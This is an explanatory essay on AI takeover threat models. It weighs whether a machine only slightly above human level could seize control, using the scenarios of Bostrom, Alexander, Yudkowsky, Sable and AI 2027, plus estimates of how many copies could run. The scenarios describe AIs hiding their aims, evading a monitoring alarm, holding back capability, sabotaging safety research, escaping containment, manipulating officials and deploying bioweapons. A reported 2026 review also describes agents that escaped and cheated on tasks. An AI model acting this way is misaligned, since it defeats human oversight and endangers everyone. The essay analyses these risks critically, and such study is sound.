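# Is a Superintelligence Only a Few Steps from Seizing Control of the World?

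## What is being claimed, and what does it have to do with a ceiling on intelligence?

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems would gain control of the world, and people would be unable to take it back. Accounts of a takeover usually involve a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. Some writers on AI risk think an AI could take control if it were only slightly more capable than human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task that a skilled person can do at a computer. If they are right, a natural limit on how intelligent machines can become would give people little protection, because the danger would begin below the limit.

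People have argued about a limit on intelligence since at least 2017. That year the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, published *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. It answered an essay in which François Chollet, the inventor of the deep-learning library Keras, argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress speeds up. In March 2026 Chollet suggested why machines might level off not far above people. Chollet wrote that raising intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, and a ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder.

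One reply accepts that intelligence has a limit but denies that this makes people safer. The forum post *What if superintelligence is just weak* says that "it doesn't actually take superintelligence to wipe out or disempower humanity." An AI would only have to be better than people at what matters in the contest. The post was arguing against a different sceptic, Dean Ball, a former adviser on AI at the Trump White House. Ball's essay *2023* (the title is not its date) places the obstacles to a takeover more in the world than in the AI. Ball argues that intelligence is not omnipotence, and that even a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended, would fail with no safeguards in its way, because taking over the world "involves too many steps that require capital" and dealings with systems that are hard to predict.

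Chollet and Ball doubt different things, though people often confuse the two in debates. Chollet doubts that there is much headroom, meaning the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Ball doubts that the returns to intelligence are high, meaning how much more an agent can achieve in the world for each gain in ability. The reply that a takeover "wouldn't take much more than human ability" is a fair answer to Chollet, but it only restates the disagreement with Ball, who disputes how much ability a takeover would take.

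### Three levels of ability

It helps to put the argument in terms of three levels on a scale of ability. Let H be human-level AI. Let T be the takeover threshold, the lowest level of AI ability at which a takeover attempt would probably succeed. Let C be the intelligence ceiling, the highest level of ability that any machine could reach in practice. Then:

- A takeover is possible only if C ≥ T.
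- The short-path claim is that T lies close to H.
- The sceptic about headroom claims that C lies close to H.

The last two claims are compatible, but together they don't settle whether an AI could take control. Suppose H is 100 and T is 110. A ceiling at 105 would keep people safe and a ceiling at 115 would not, though both are "not far above us". A sceptic who relies on the ceiling therefore has to show that C is below T, which is much harder than showing that C is low. The short-path claim is also incomplete, because even if T is very near H, C could be nearer still. And if T is at or below H, no ceiling that permits human-level AI protects anyone.

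C ≥ T is necessary for a takeover but not sufficient. Somebody would also have to build an AI at that level, and the AI would have to attempt a takeover. The short-path claim concerns only whether an AI could take over, not whether it would want to. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) treats these two questions in separate parts.

T also moves. It depends on what the AI already controls and on what defences people have built. *What if superintelligence is just weak* asks the reader to imagine owning a tiger cub and to think ahead to what the animal could do in a year. Then it describes a future with a billion robots and with AI running the armed forces, the media, the biolabs and critical infrastructure. In that world T may well be low. But the example gets its low threshold by handing the AI most of the world's hard power, the ability to compel by force as armies and police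 do, before the contest begins. It supports a claim about where society is heading, and tells us little about how far a clever AI would get in the world as it is. (One participant in the discussion below the post doubted that even control of the military and access to biolabs would guarantee the death of most of humanity. That may be right, but extinction is a more demanding outcome than loss of control.)

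Defences raise the threshold. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), Alexander imagines friendly AIs warning that some virus could become a superpathogen. In his scenario, millions of AIs then work on vaccines, so the first AI malevolent enough to use the pathogen can't succeed that way. The same machine could therefore be above the threshold in one year and below it in another.

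Treating intelligence as a single scale is a simplification, and the people most worried about takeover say so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president, concede the point in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also concede that gains in intelligence may not always turn directly into gains in power. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts that weak AIs will have a mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and that strong ones will fall well outside the human range.

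The argument still works if we replace the point T with all the combinations of skills that would suffice for a takeover. A ceiling then protects people only if it rules out every such combination. A hard limit on forecasting elections would not help if skill at breaking into computers were enough. An AI can also use some skills to gain others. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the example of an AI that uses its strength in AI research to build social skills it lacked.

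Ability also includes more than cleverness. In his FAQ, Alexander imagines moving an AI as good as Einstein to a computer two hundred times faster. Its thoughts are the same, but a breakthrough that took five years now takes about a week. Chollet accepts that machines have this sort of advantage in speed and memory, but holds that people can get most of it from external tools. So a bound on how well a mind can reason is not by itself a bound on C.

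### What "a few steps" can mean

Someone who says that AI is a few steps from control of the world may mean a few gains in ability, a few actions in a plan, or a short time. An invented example, in which human-level AI scores 100 points for ability, shows how much these can differ. The time from human-level AI to control is the number of points still to gain divided by the rate of progress, plus the time it takes to carry out the plan.

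| What is small | Gain needed (T − H) | Rate of progress | Actions in the plan | Time to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the gain | 5 points | 1 point every 4 years | 300, over 10 months | about 21 years |
| Only the number of actions | 200 points | 10 points a year | 3, over 3 days | about 20 years |
| Only the time | 200 points | 100 points a week | 300, over 4 weeks | 6 weeks |

Of the three, only the gain in ability bears directly on the ceiling, because it determines where T is. It is also the hardest to state, since "close" needs a unit. Two made-up scales in Alexander's FAQ show the difficulty. On one, a village idiot scores 60, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On the other, which Alexander thinks fits evolution and neuroscience better, the same three score 90, 98 and 100. An AI as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond the village idiot would be 140 points above Einstein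 on the first scale and 10 points above him on the second, so whether it is far past human level or just past it depends on the scale. Comparing C with T requires only an ordering, not a unit, which is a reason to prefer that comparison to talk of distances.

Ball's complaint about "too many steps" concerns the number of actions, which matters indirectly because each added action is another chance to fail and so raises T. If each action independently has a 90% chance of success and one failure ends the attempt, a five-action plan works about 59% of the time and a fifty-action plan about 0.5% of the time. If each action is 99% reliable, the fifty-action plan works about 60% of the time. So a long plan is possible in principle but requires a more reliable planner. This calculation leaves out that a real AI could often retry or change course, which would raise its chances, and that people who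 notice an early action may make later ones harder, which would lower them.

What people can do in response depends on how much time they have. Writers call the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence a fast or slow takeoff, depending on how long it lasts. Alexander supposes that machines gain two points a year. On the first scale, they need fifty years to get from the average person to Einstein, which is long enough to test them and build institutions around them. On the second, they need one year, and superintelligence follows five years after that. Alexander bases the second scale on evolution, which took about fifty million years to get from rat-like creatures to chimpanzees, about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans, and needed no further work to produce an Einstein. This is decent evidence that the human range is narrow, at least when measured in evolutionary effort,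 but it doesn't show where in or above that range T lies.

### From *Superintelligence* to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Bostrom's book supplied much of the vocabulary, including the decisive strategic advantage: a lead in technology and other assets large enough for complete world domination. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique, sets Bostrom's argument out as numbered propositions, and in that form the road to control runs through an intelligence explosion. The rate at which a system's intelligence I grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, O, divided by its resistance to improvement, R:

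dI/dt = O/R

If the system contributes to its own improvement, O rises with I. If R also stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. The system then gains its decisive strategic advantage by getting far ahead of everyone else.

Benthall's objection is that R may rise as well, since a system will find the easy improvements first. If both O and R rise in a straight line with I, the rate of growth settles towards a constant and there is no explosion. Benthall infers that there would be much less risk of catastrophe. But growth at a steady rate still reaches any fixed threshold in the end. In terms of the three levels, this part of the critique lengthens the time and leaves C and T where they were. (Benthall also argues that some parts of prediction have hard limits, and that does bear on C.)

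Bostrom's route does need plenty of room above the human level, so a low enough ceiling on intelligence would block it. Alexander's 2016 FAQ keeps this requirement but shortens the plan. A superintelligence writes a virus that copies it onto the world's computers, gains control of those that target nuclear weapons, forces people to bargain, and uses what it extracts to start an industrial base. The plan takes only about four actions, but the AI carrying them out is as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a village idiot.

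Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, explicitly raises the possibility that a smaller lead might be enough. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists two ways AI might destroy humanity rapidly: by reaching "exceptional heights of intelligence", or through "highly destructive ideas being available to minds only mildly beyond our own". Grace was setting out the case to find flaws in it, and doubts that an AI somewhat cleverer than a person would gain the power of a whole society. Still, the second possibility is the plainest form of the short-path claim, and it makes T depend on how hard the most dangerous inventions are to find, which nobody knows.

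Alexander and Yudkowsky disagree about how high T is. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Alexander argues that a "world-killer" would have to invent superweapons by itself, in secret, while people stood ready to shut it off. He reasons that Einstein and von Neumann could not have done that, so T must lie above their level, perhaps far above. He suggests picturing AI at the level of human genius in the 2030s and world-killers in the 2040s. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky thinks an intellect only a little above the greatest human geniuses might manage it. On this view, an AI at von Neumann's level could learn enough about nanotechnology to secretly train a second, specialised AI that designs the weapon. Both views are guesses about a technology that does not exist, and some scientists think such a weapon is physically impossible. Alexander adds that if there are no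 superweapons to find, hostile AIs could instead wait while people delegate more and more of the economy, industry and the military to them, which would lower T without any increase in the AIs' ability.

MIRI has never relied on a low threshold alone. *The Problem* argues that there is no ceiling at the human level and that AI is unlikely to stay near it for long. It gives the example of Go, where programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument in 2025 in *But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, writing that researchers will probably overcome any remaining obstacles and that present AIs might even "quietly cross some threshold" without a further breakthrough. If they are right about C, the exact position of T matters little, because AI will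 pass it anyway. The short path therefore matters much only to readers who think they are wrong about C.

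## What steps would take a capable AI to control of the world?

The takeover threshold T depends on what an AI would have to do to take control. Five published scenarios have shaped much of the discussion, and the steps they involve differ widely. In one, the AI needs some custom laboratory work and one gullible helper. In another, it spends more than two years as a trusted adviser to governments before it turns on anyone.

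### Bostrom's superpowers and phases

The sixth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the usual starting point. Bostrom picks out six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI seeking control of the world, and calls them superpowers. These are their uses, according to *Superintelligence 8*:

- **Intelligence amplification:** the AI makes itself more intelligent.
- **Strategizing:** it plans for distant goals and gets past opponents.
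- **Social manipulation:** it wins supporters, steers what people do and talks its way out of confinement.
- **Hacking:** it steals money and computing power, or breaks out.
- **Technology research:** it develops weapons, surveillance or space transport.
- **Economic productivity:** it earns money to spend on everything else.

An AI wouldn't need all six at the start, because it could use some of them to gain the others. An AI that is good only at breaking into computers could steal processing power, run more copies of itself and set them to work on research. But some of these steps depend on people cooperating. Money, unlike a stolen computer, is a claim on other people, who can stop honouring it. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried that an AI that only traded shares could end up with a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would sooner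 close the stock markets for good. That seems right, at least if people notice in time.

Bostrom's definition of a superpower is also very demanding, because an ability counts only if the AI substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined. A hacking superpower, for example, would require an AI to outdo not just any single hacker but all hackers, everyone who defends computers and every other AI put together. Assuming that an AI has one superpower therefore means assuming that it already surpasses the rest of the world in one area. The rest of the takeover then needs little further argument, and the hard part is explaining how the AI gets its first superpower.

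Bostrom's explanation is an intelligence explosion, and it takes up the first half of a sequence with four phases:

1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed" AI, which gradually becomes useful for improving itself.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The AI takes over most of that work and sets off an intelligence explosion. It may also pick up whichever superpowers it lacked.
3. **Covert preparation.** The AI makes a long-term plan, hides its intentions so that nobody shuts it down, and escapes from human control if it has to.
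4. **Overt implementation.** The AI no longer needs to hide, and carries out the plan. It might begin by killing the people who could oppose it.

The AI is already a superintelligence by the end of the second phase, before it has done anything against people. So the sequence doesn't show how little ability would be enough to take control.

T is the ability an AI needs to win while people resist. Bostrom describes another threshold that looks low and is easy to mistake for T. It is the ability a "wise singleton" would need to take over much of the reachable universe, where a wise singleton is a single united agent that is patient, careful about risks to its survival, and without opponents. Bostrom thinks human intelligence would be enough. Because this threshold assumes there are no opponents, we can't infer from it how high T is.

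The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes a more basic premise, that a large gain in intelligence brings a large gain in power. Bostrom points to the small increase in brain size and complexity that made humans dominant. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, Davis answers that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. A superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, smarter but hardly in charge. Davis's example shows that intelligence can increase for a long time without much gain in power, but it doesn't show whether there is another jump in power or at what level of intelligence it would come.

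### Two short routes

Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* gives a much shorter plan, in which the AI goes from computer networks to extortion to an industrial base. Alexander offers it in reply to the objection that a lone superintelligence among humans would do no better than a lone human among lions, who gets torn to pieces. He answers that the lone human has no materials to make tools from, while the AI would have all of human civilisation to work with.

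To make a takeover seem plausible, Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* names two people as lower bounds on what a superintelligence could do. Hitler took over much of a continent with oratory and an understanding of prejudice. Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, turned one post on an internet forum into a fortune of billions. But Hitler had an economic depression and millions of followers to work with, he needed years, and other countries combined to defeat him. Nakamoto is one success selected from a great many people who have posted clever designs on forums. The examples show that persuasion and programming can sometimes bring enormous gains from a small start, but not that an AI could count on such gains.

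Alexander does better on the step before all this, in which the AI gets access to the outside world. He argued in 2016 that an AI sealed in a cave would be safe but useless. Once its keepers ask it for a cancer drug and mass-produce whatever it suggests, it can affect millions of people. Meanwhile, other teams are building their own AIs. His argument has held up well. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares recall people's assurances that nobody would be dumb enough to connect a smart AI to the internet. Companies now sell AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, and customers buy them partly to use a browser.

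Yudkowsky's own best-known route, described in a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, involves no extortion. An AI works out how to make tiny machines from biological molecules, orders the parts from commercial laboratories, and pays or tricks someone into putting them together. The first machines are crude, but they can build better ones, and before long the AI has a manufacturing base that only it controls. Yudkowsky guessed that this could take about a week once the AI could solve the protein-folding problem, which is to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence.

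Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem in 2020 for single proteins, and no such machines followed. This is only weak evidence against the route, because AlphaFold is a tool with no plans of its own, and predicting the shape of a natural protein is much easier than inventing a machine made of new ones. Still, Yudkowsky had counted the time to such machines from the solution of that problem, which was evidently not the hard part. His earlier forecasts about this technology were also too confident. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", and adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The failed date is a reason to distrust Yudkowsky's sense of how soon such machines might come, but it has little bearing on whether physics allows them, and nearly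 everything on this route depends on whether it does.

### Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* no longer relies on a single invention. One of its three parts tells the story of Sable, an AI just trained by a fictional company called Galvanic. The video channel AI in Context made a film of the story and published a list of the changes it made, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which quotes many of the book's assumptions. Sable has a long-term memory, reasons in strings of numbers instead of English, and gets better the more machines it runs on. Galvanic lets it think about mathematics for sixteen hours on 200,000 processors, each producing a hundred of these strings a second, for a total of more than a trillion strings. If each were worth one word, a person would need about fourteen thousand years to think as much.

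During those hours Sable develops ways of thinking so different from the old ones that an alarm Galvanic had tested on earlier models fails to go off. Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers, so it repeats certain thoughts while solving problems to make the training strengthen them in later copies. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was unsolved at the time of the book, but it holds back to avoid attention.

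Then Sable gets copies of itself running outside Galvanic's control. Some of the copies break back into the company and replace Sable-mini, the smaller model that Galvanic is about to produce, with a version that Sable prefers. Sable gathers money, computing power and human helpers, and builds an obedient version of itself that specialises in biomedicine. A pandemic follows in several waves, and the weakened survivors rely on AI for medicine and labour. Sable becomes a superintelligence and stops needing people only near the end.

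Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim a takeover would need all these stages. They explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible story. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped straight to superintelligence. They also wanted to show how many options an escaped AI would have.

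AI in Context changed the story in the other direction, making its Sable closer to a scaled-up version of present models. It reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and adjusts its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In the channel's view, a risky scenario may not need any major breakthrough in how AI works. That is plausible for the escape, but it is harder to say whether such a system could also carry out the later stages, and the revised script doesn't show that it could.

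The obvious objection to the story is that Galvanic is careless. The authors accept that with a more careful company, a smarter AI would get out later. They think somebody will slip up eventually unless humanity stops building such systems. They concede that caution raises T, but argue that AI will keep improving until it reaches that level. This defence works only if the ceiling C is high.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), published on the book's first anniversary, reviews the year since. It reports that by March 2026 Anthropic had an AI with the hacking ability of a nation state. In May, AI agents got loose inside OpenAI and soon reached the internet, and in July they began to break into other companies' systems. In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. The paper also describes swarms of agents that coordinated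 to cheat on tasks, get resources and internet access, and choose leaders. These events resemble Sable's early moves and make that part of the story much harder to dismiss as fantasy. But a good deal of the agents' effort reportedly went into cheating on tasks, which is far from a plan to rule the world, and nothing that happened that year resembled the story's pandemic or an economy that runs without people.

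### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes an AI that, unlike Sable, never has to escape, because people keep giving it more power. The scenario has two endings, and AI takes control in the one where the leading company decides to keep racing.

By September 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain has an AI called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies of it, each at about fifty times human thinking speed. Agent-4 is misaligned, and the company finds evidence that it may be sabotaging safety research. An oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

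Agent-5 spends the last weeks of 2027 winning the trust of executives, members of Congress and military leaders, mostly by giving them excellent advice. In 2028 it persuades the American armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. Both countries put AI into their militaries and set aside zones for robot factories, which turn out a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two sides agree to replace their AIs with a shared successor. People take this for a peace treaty, but it is a bargain between the AIs. In mid-2030 the shared AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

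In AI 2027, people lose control long before the AI kills them. The scenario puts their last plausible chance to keep control of their future in December 2027. Even then, Agent-5 could not be confident of winning an open fight, because people could probably still switch it off. It succeeds because almost nobody in charge wants to switch it off.

The political steps also require less skill than one might think. Kokotajlo and colleagues doubt that even a superintelligence could talk any given person into anything, so their scenario doesn't include that ability. They think the plot would work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This gives only limited support to a low T, because a typical lobbyist doesn't have a product that everyone in government wants to use for hours a day. Agent-5 has one because it is far better than people at nearly everything else.

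The AI Futures Project still expects the first step, a superhuman AI researcher, on roughly the original schedule. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) reports that the project's November 2026 update predicts this step sometime in 2027 if things continue as they are. The forecast is about research ability, and the later steps could still fail even if it comes true.

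### How the five compare

| Scenario | Steps | Ability assumed | Human help needed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's molecular route (2008) | About 4 | Enough to invent molecular machines | Commercial laboratories and one unwitting helper | About a week |
| Bostrom's phases (2014) | 4 | Superintelligence before any hostile act | Researchers build the seed AI | Not fixed |
| Alexander's chain (2016) | About 4 | As far above Einstein as Einstein is above a village idiot | Governments give in to threats | Not stated |
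| Sable (2025) | About 7 | An extremely fast researcher at first, a superintelligence only near the end | Helpers, and later the survivors of a pandemic | Sixteen hours for the first moves, much longer for the rest |
| Race ending of *AI 2027* (2025) | About 7 | The world's best AI researcher at first, a superintelligence within months | A company, two governments and their armies hand over power | Just under three years |

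The less help an AI gets from people, the more it generally has to be able to do for itself. Yudkowsky's AI gets almost no help and has to invent a technology that nobody knows how to make. The AIs in *AI 2027* get so much help that they can be patient and mostly follow the rules. Someone might therefore think T is low either because a powerful invention may be easy to find or because people may hand over most of what an AI would need.

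### The arithmetic of chains and alternative routes

Suppose a route to control has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have worked. The chance that all six succeed is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

Suppose an AI can try three such routes. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.26)³, or about 60%. But if all three fail for the same reason, perhaps because someone notices the AI and cuts its power, the chance stays near 26%.

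Real routes would probably share some steps and differ in others. If the first *k* of the six steps are common to all three routes, the chance that at least one works is

0.8ᵏ × [1 − (1 − 0.8⁶⁻ᵏ)³]

| Steps that all three routes share | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 5 | 33% |
| All 6 | 26% |

An AI's chance of taking control can't be higher than its chance of completing the steps that every route shares. If there are three shared steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the overall chance is at most about 51%, even with a thousand routes. If one shared step has only a 10% chance, the overall chance can't exceed 10%.

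Ball objects that takeover requires too many steps, all of which have to go right. Chilson (2026) makes a related complaint in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, calling the case in Yudkowsky and Soares's book a "daisy chain" of thought experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares think that many routes lead to takeover, so blocking one barely helps. Both sides can be right about part of the process. The five scenarios differ a lot in the middle, where the AI may rely on extortion, an invention, a pandemic or years of lobbying. But in nearly all of them the AI has to hide its aims, or at least avoid provoking a shutdown, until it is strong enough, and all of them end with machines that can build and maintain things without people. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how hard these common steps are, since a very hard one would be a bottleneck for most or all of the routes.

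The calculation can mislead in either direction. One problem is that the number of steps depends partly on how the storyteller divides the scenario. One step with an 80% chance of success is equivalent to two steps with about 89% each. Someone who splits six steps into twelve but still gives each one 80% will lower the overall estimate from 26% to 7% without any new evidence about AI.

A second problem is that success at one step is evidence of the AI's ability. Suppose we think the AI is equally likely to be strong, with a 95% chance of success at every step, or weak, with a 65% chance. Its chance at the first step is 80%, as before. But a strong AI completes all six steps 74% of the time and a weak one 8% of the time, so the overall chance is about 41%. Multiplying 80% by itself six times gives too low a figure, because an AI that has completed five steps is probably strong and so has a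 better than 80% chance at the sixth.

Repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success, just as alternative routes do. If three AIs try one after another, each with a 26% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60%. Yudkowsky and Soares make roughly this argument when they say that a careful company only delays a takeover. The 60% figure assumes that people learn nothing from the failures. A publicly visible failure would probably lead to tighter controls, or even to the halt in AI development that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

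### Which steps have an argument behind them?

The percentages above are invented, so the argument depends on the support for each step. The writers have mostly made the best case for the early steps. AI systems already have access to the outside world, and Kokotajlo and colleagues published separate forecasts for self-improvement and explained their reasoning. Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027* with them, writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that sceptics expect bottlenecks both in AI progress itself, such as a shortage of computing power, and in the use of AI in the economy, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. *AI 2027* disputes the first kind. Smarter researchers can use computing power more efficiently, and Alexander attributes about half of AI's scaling since 2020 to better algorithms. That trend may not last, but the argument is substantive and others can check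 his figure.

The claim about factories also has some support. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that an independent robot economy could double in about a year, based on comparisons such as the conversion of industry during the Second World War and modern car factories, which make roughly their own weight in cars in under a year. But a car factory can't make another car factory, and it relies on thousands of suppliers, so the comparison leaves out most of the difficulty. Whether an AI could keep an economy running is a large, separate question.

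The final attacks have the least support. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science-fiction writer, complains that such scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and then cover the killing in two or three vague paragraphs. Kaveh thinks they treat the physical world like a hackable computer, when moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time and a worldwide attack is very hard to prepare unseen. This is a fair description of the last pages of *AI 2027*, where the biological attack takes up a few sentences. But Kaveh is arguing against extinction, and by the time of the attack the AI has run the factories and the armies for a year or more, so people have lost control whether or not it could kill them all. The point about moving material is a stronger objection to the takeover itself,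 since it also applies to the robot build-up.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, argues that the scenario lets the leading AI gain almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about where it is. In the scenario, most diseases can be cured by 2029, and a world with such medicine should be better at stopping a biological attack in 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues have a partial answer, because in their story the same AI runs most of the medicine and the defence. The objection is stronger against a lone AI like Sable, because the defenders could have capable AI of their own.

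Bostrom hardly tries to show the final steps. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of his sixth chapter, quotes him as reasoning "without knowing anything about the detailed means" that a superintelligence would use. He concludes that it would probably turn the earth's resources to its own goals if it had no intellectual equals and people had not prepared effective safeguards. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's argument hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, condenses the chapter into the single premise that a seed superintelligence has the means to bring any resources on earth, including people, under its control.

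In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the AI company Mechanize objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on vague theory, parables and the tale of Sable where readers would expect evidence. That is a little harsh, since the tale illustrates an argument made elsewhere in the book. But each detail added to a story makes it feel more real to readers and less likely to come true exactly as told. A scenario can show that a route has no obvious gap, or help people find the gaps, but it can't show how probable the route is.

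People who reason as Bostrom does often appeal to chess. A beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict a single move. Kaveh replies that the physical world is not a chessboard, which is true but may dismiss the analogy too quickly. Skill makes a player likely to find a winning line if the position contains one, but a grandmaster who starts with only a king cannot win. So it matters what the AI starts with, and whether there are superweapons or quick ways to build an industry for it to discover. More intelligence would not change these facts.

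The appeal to chess also works only if one player is much stronger than the other. We might expect a superintelligence to find most of the routes that exist, but an AI only slightly better than people would miss many of them. Someone arguing that T lies close to human-level AI therefore can't fill in a missing step by saying that the AI would think of something. A very capable person, or many copies of one, must plausibly be able to manage each step. Of the five scenarios, *AI 2027* comes nearest to this in its political steps, where competent lobbying is enough and people hand over the factories and the armies themselves.

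## Would AI as good as people, or only slightly better, be enough?

There are two arguments that an AI at or slightly above human level could take over without an invention that only a far greater mind could make. The first is that people can copy an AI, so a single human-level system could soon become a population the size of a large country's. The second is that small advantages have occasionally let a few hundred soldiers bring down an empire, so a slight advantage over people might be enough for an AI.

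### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the argument about numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves aside why they would want to, and supposes that, for some strange reason, people keep building human-level AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

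The size of the population follows from a difference in cost. Training an AI, the process by which it learns from data, takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and running the finished system takes far less. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing power that human-level AI would need partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train the system and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run one copy. The estimate then goes like this:

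1. The operations used in training would pay for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time.
2. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so that is about 320 million years of running time.
3. If training took a year, the same machines could run about 320 million copies at once for the following year. If it took three months, they could run four times as many for three months.
4. The world has about 5 billion people of working age, so 320 million is about 6% of them.

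Karnofsky puts the number of copies at several hundred million, which he says is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces with their reserves and 5–10% of the working-age population. These comparisons understate the hours worked, because a copy that runs all 168 hours of the week works as many hours as 4.2 people on a 40-hour week. At that rate, 320 million copies would match the hours of about 1.3 billion people. Karnofsky also thinks the number of copies would grow, because the AIs could earn money to rent more machines and find ways to use each machine more efficiently.

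The result is very sensitive to the two inputs. Karnofsky assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, and his training figure was about ten times the computing power that the report expected to be available in 2036. With the report's central values for both, the same calculation gives only 3 million copies. However, Karnofsky notes that the report's central assumptions as a whole would give a larger population than his, presumably because they involve a bigger training run in a later year.

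### What has changed since 2022

The training figure looks far too high for the systems companies have built. In late 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's machines for running models performed about 10²⁵ operations a day. At that rate, 10³⁰ operations would take about 270 years. If human-level AI needs much less training than Karnofsky assumed, it might arrive sooner, but its makers would have fewer machines left over to run copies.

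A reader of Karnofsky's post checked the ratio another way. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and mostly go through each token only once. Generating a token takes about as much computation as learning from one, give or take a factor of ten. The computation used to train a model could therefore generate roughly as many tokens as the model learned from. The reader largely accepted Karnofsky's argument in the end, but this rule gives modest numbers for models of a more familiar size. Epoch AI estimates that a person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 60 million in a working year of 250 days. If a model learned from 30 trillion tokens, its training computation could produce about 500,000 person-years of work, enough to staff a very large company for a year.

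Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power needed to run the AI, 100 trillion operations a second, has held up better. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At the pace of human thought, about 8 tokens a second, that is about 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, far below Karnofsky's estimate. But GPT-5 often needed more tokens than this pace implies. On software tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, it typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. To match a person's speed on these tasks, it would need about 3 trillion to 170 trillion operations a second, a range that includes Karnofsky's estimate.

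There are also far more machines. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The capacity to run AI agents has recently grown faster still, rising 4.6-fold in one year compared with a 2.6-fold rise in raw computing power, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. So it now makes more sense to ask how many AIs could run on all the available machines than how many could run on the machines used for one training run.

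For OpenAI alone in 2025, Epoch AI estimated the equivalent of about 7 million full-time workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power needed to run each copy gives a similar result on the same machines, 1.2 million copies working around the clock, or nearly 5 million full-time workers. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, estimated only about 6.8 million for the whole world's existing computing power. That is less than Epoch AI's central figure for one company, so these estimates depend heavily on how one defines a day's work.

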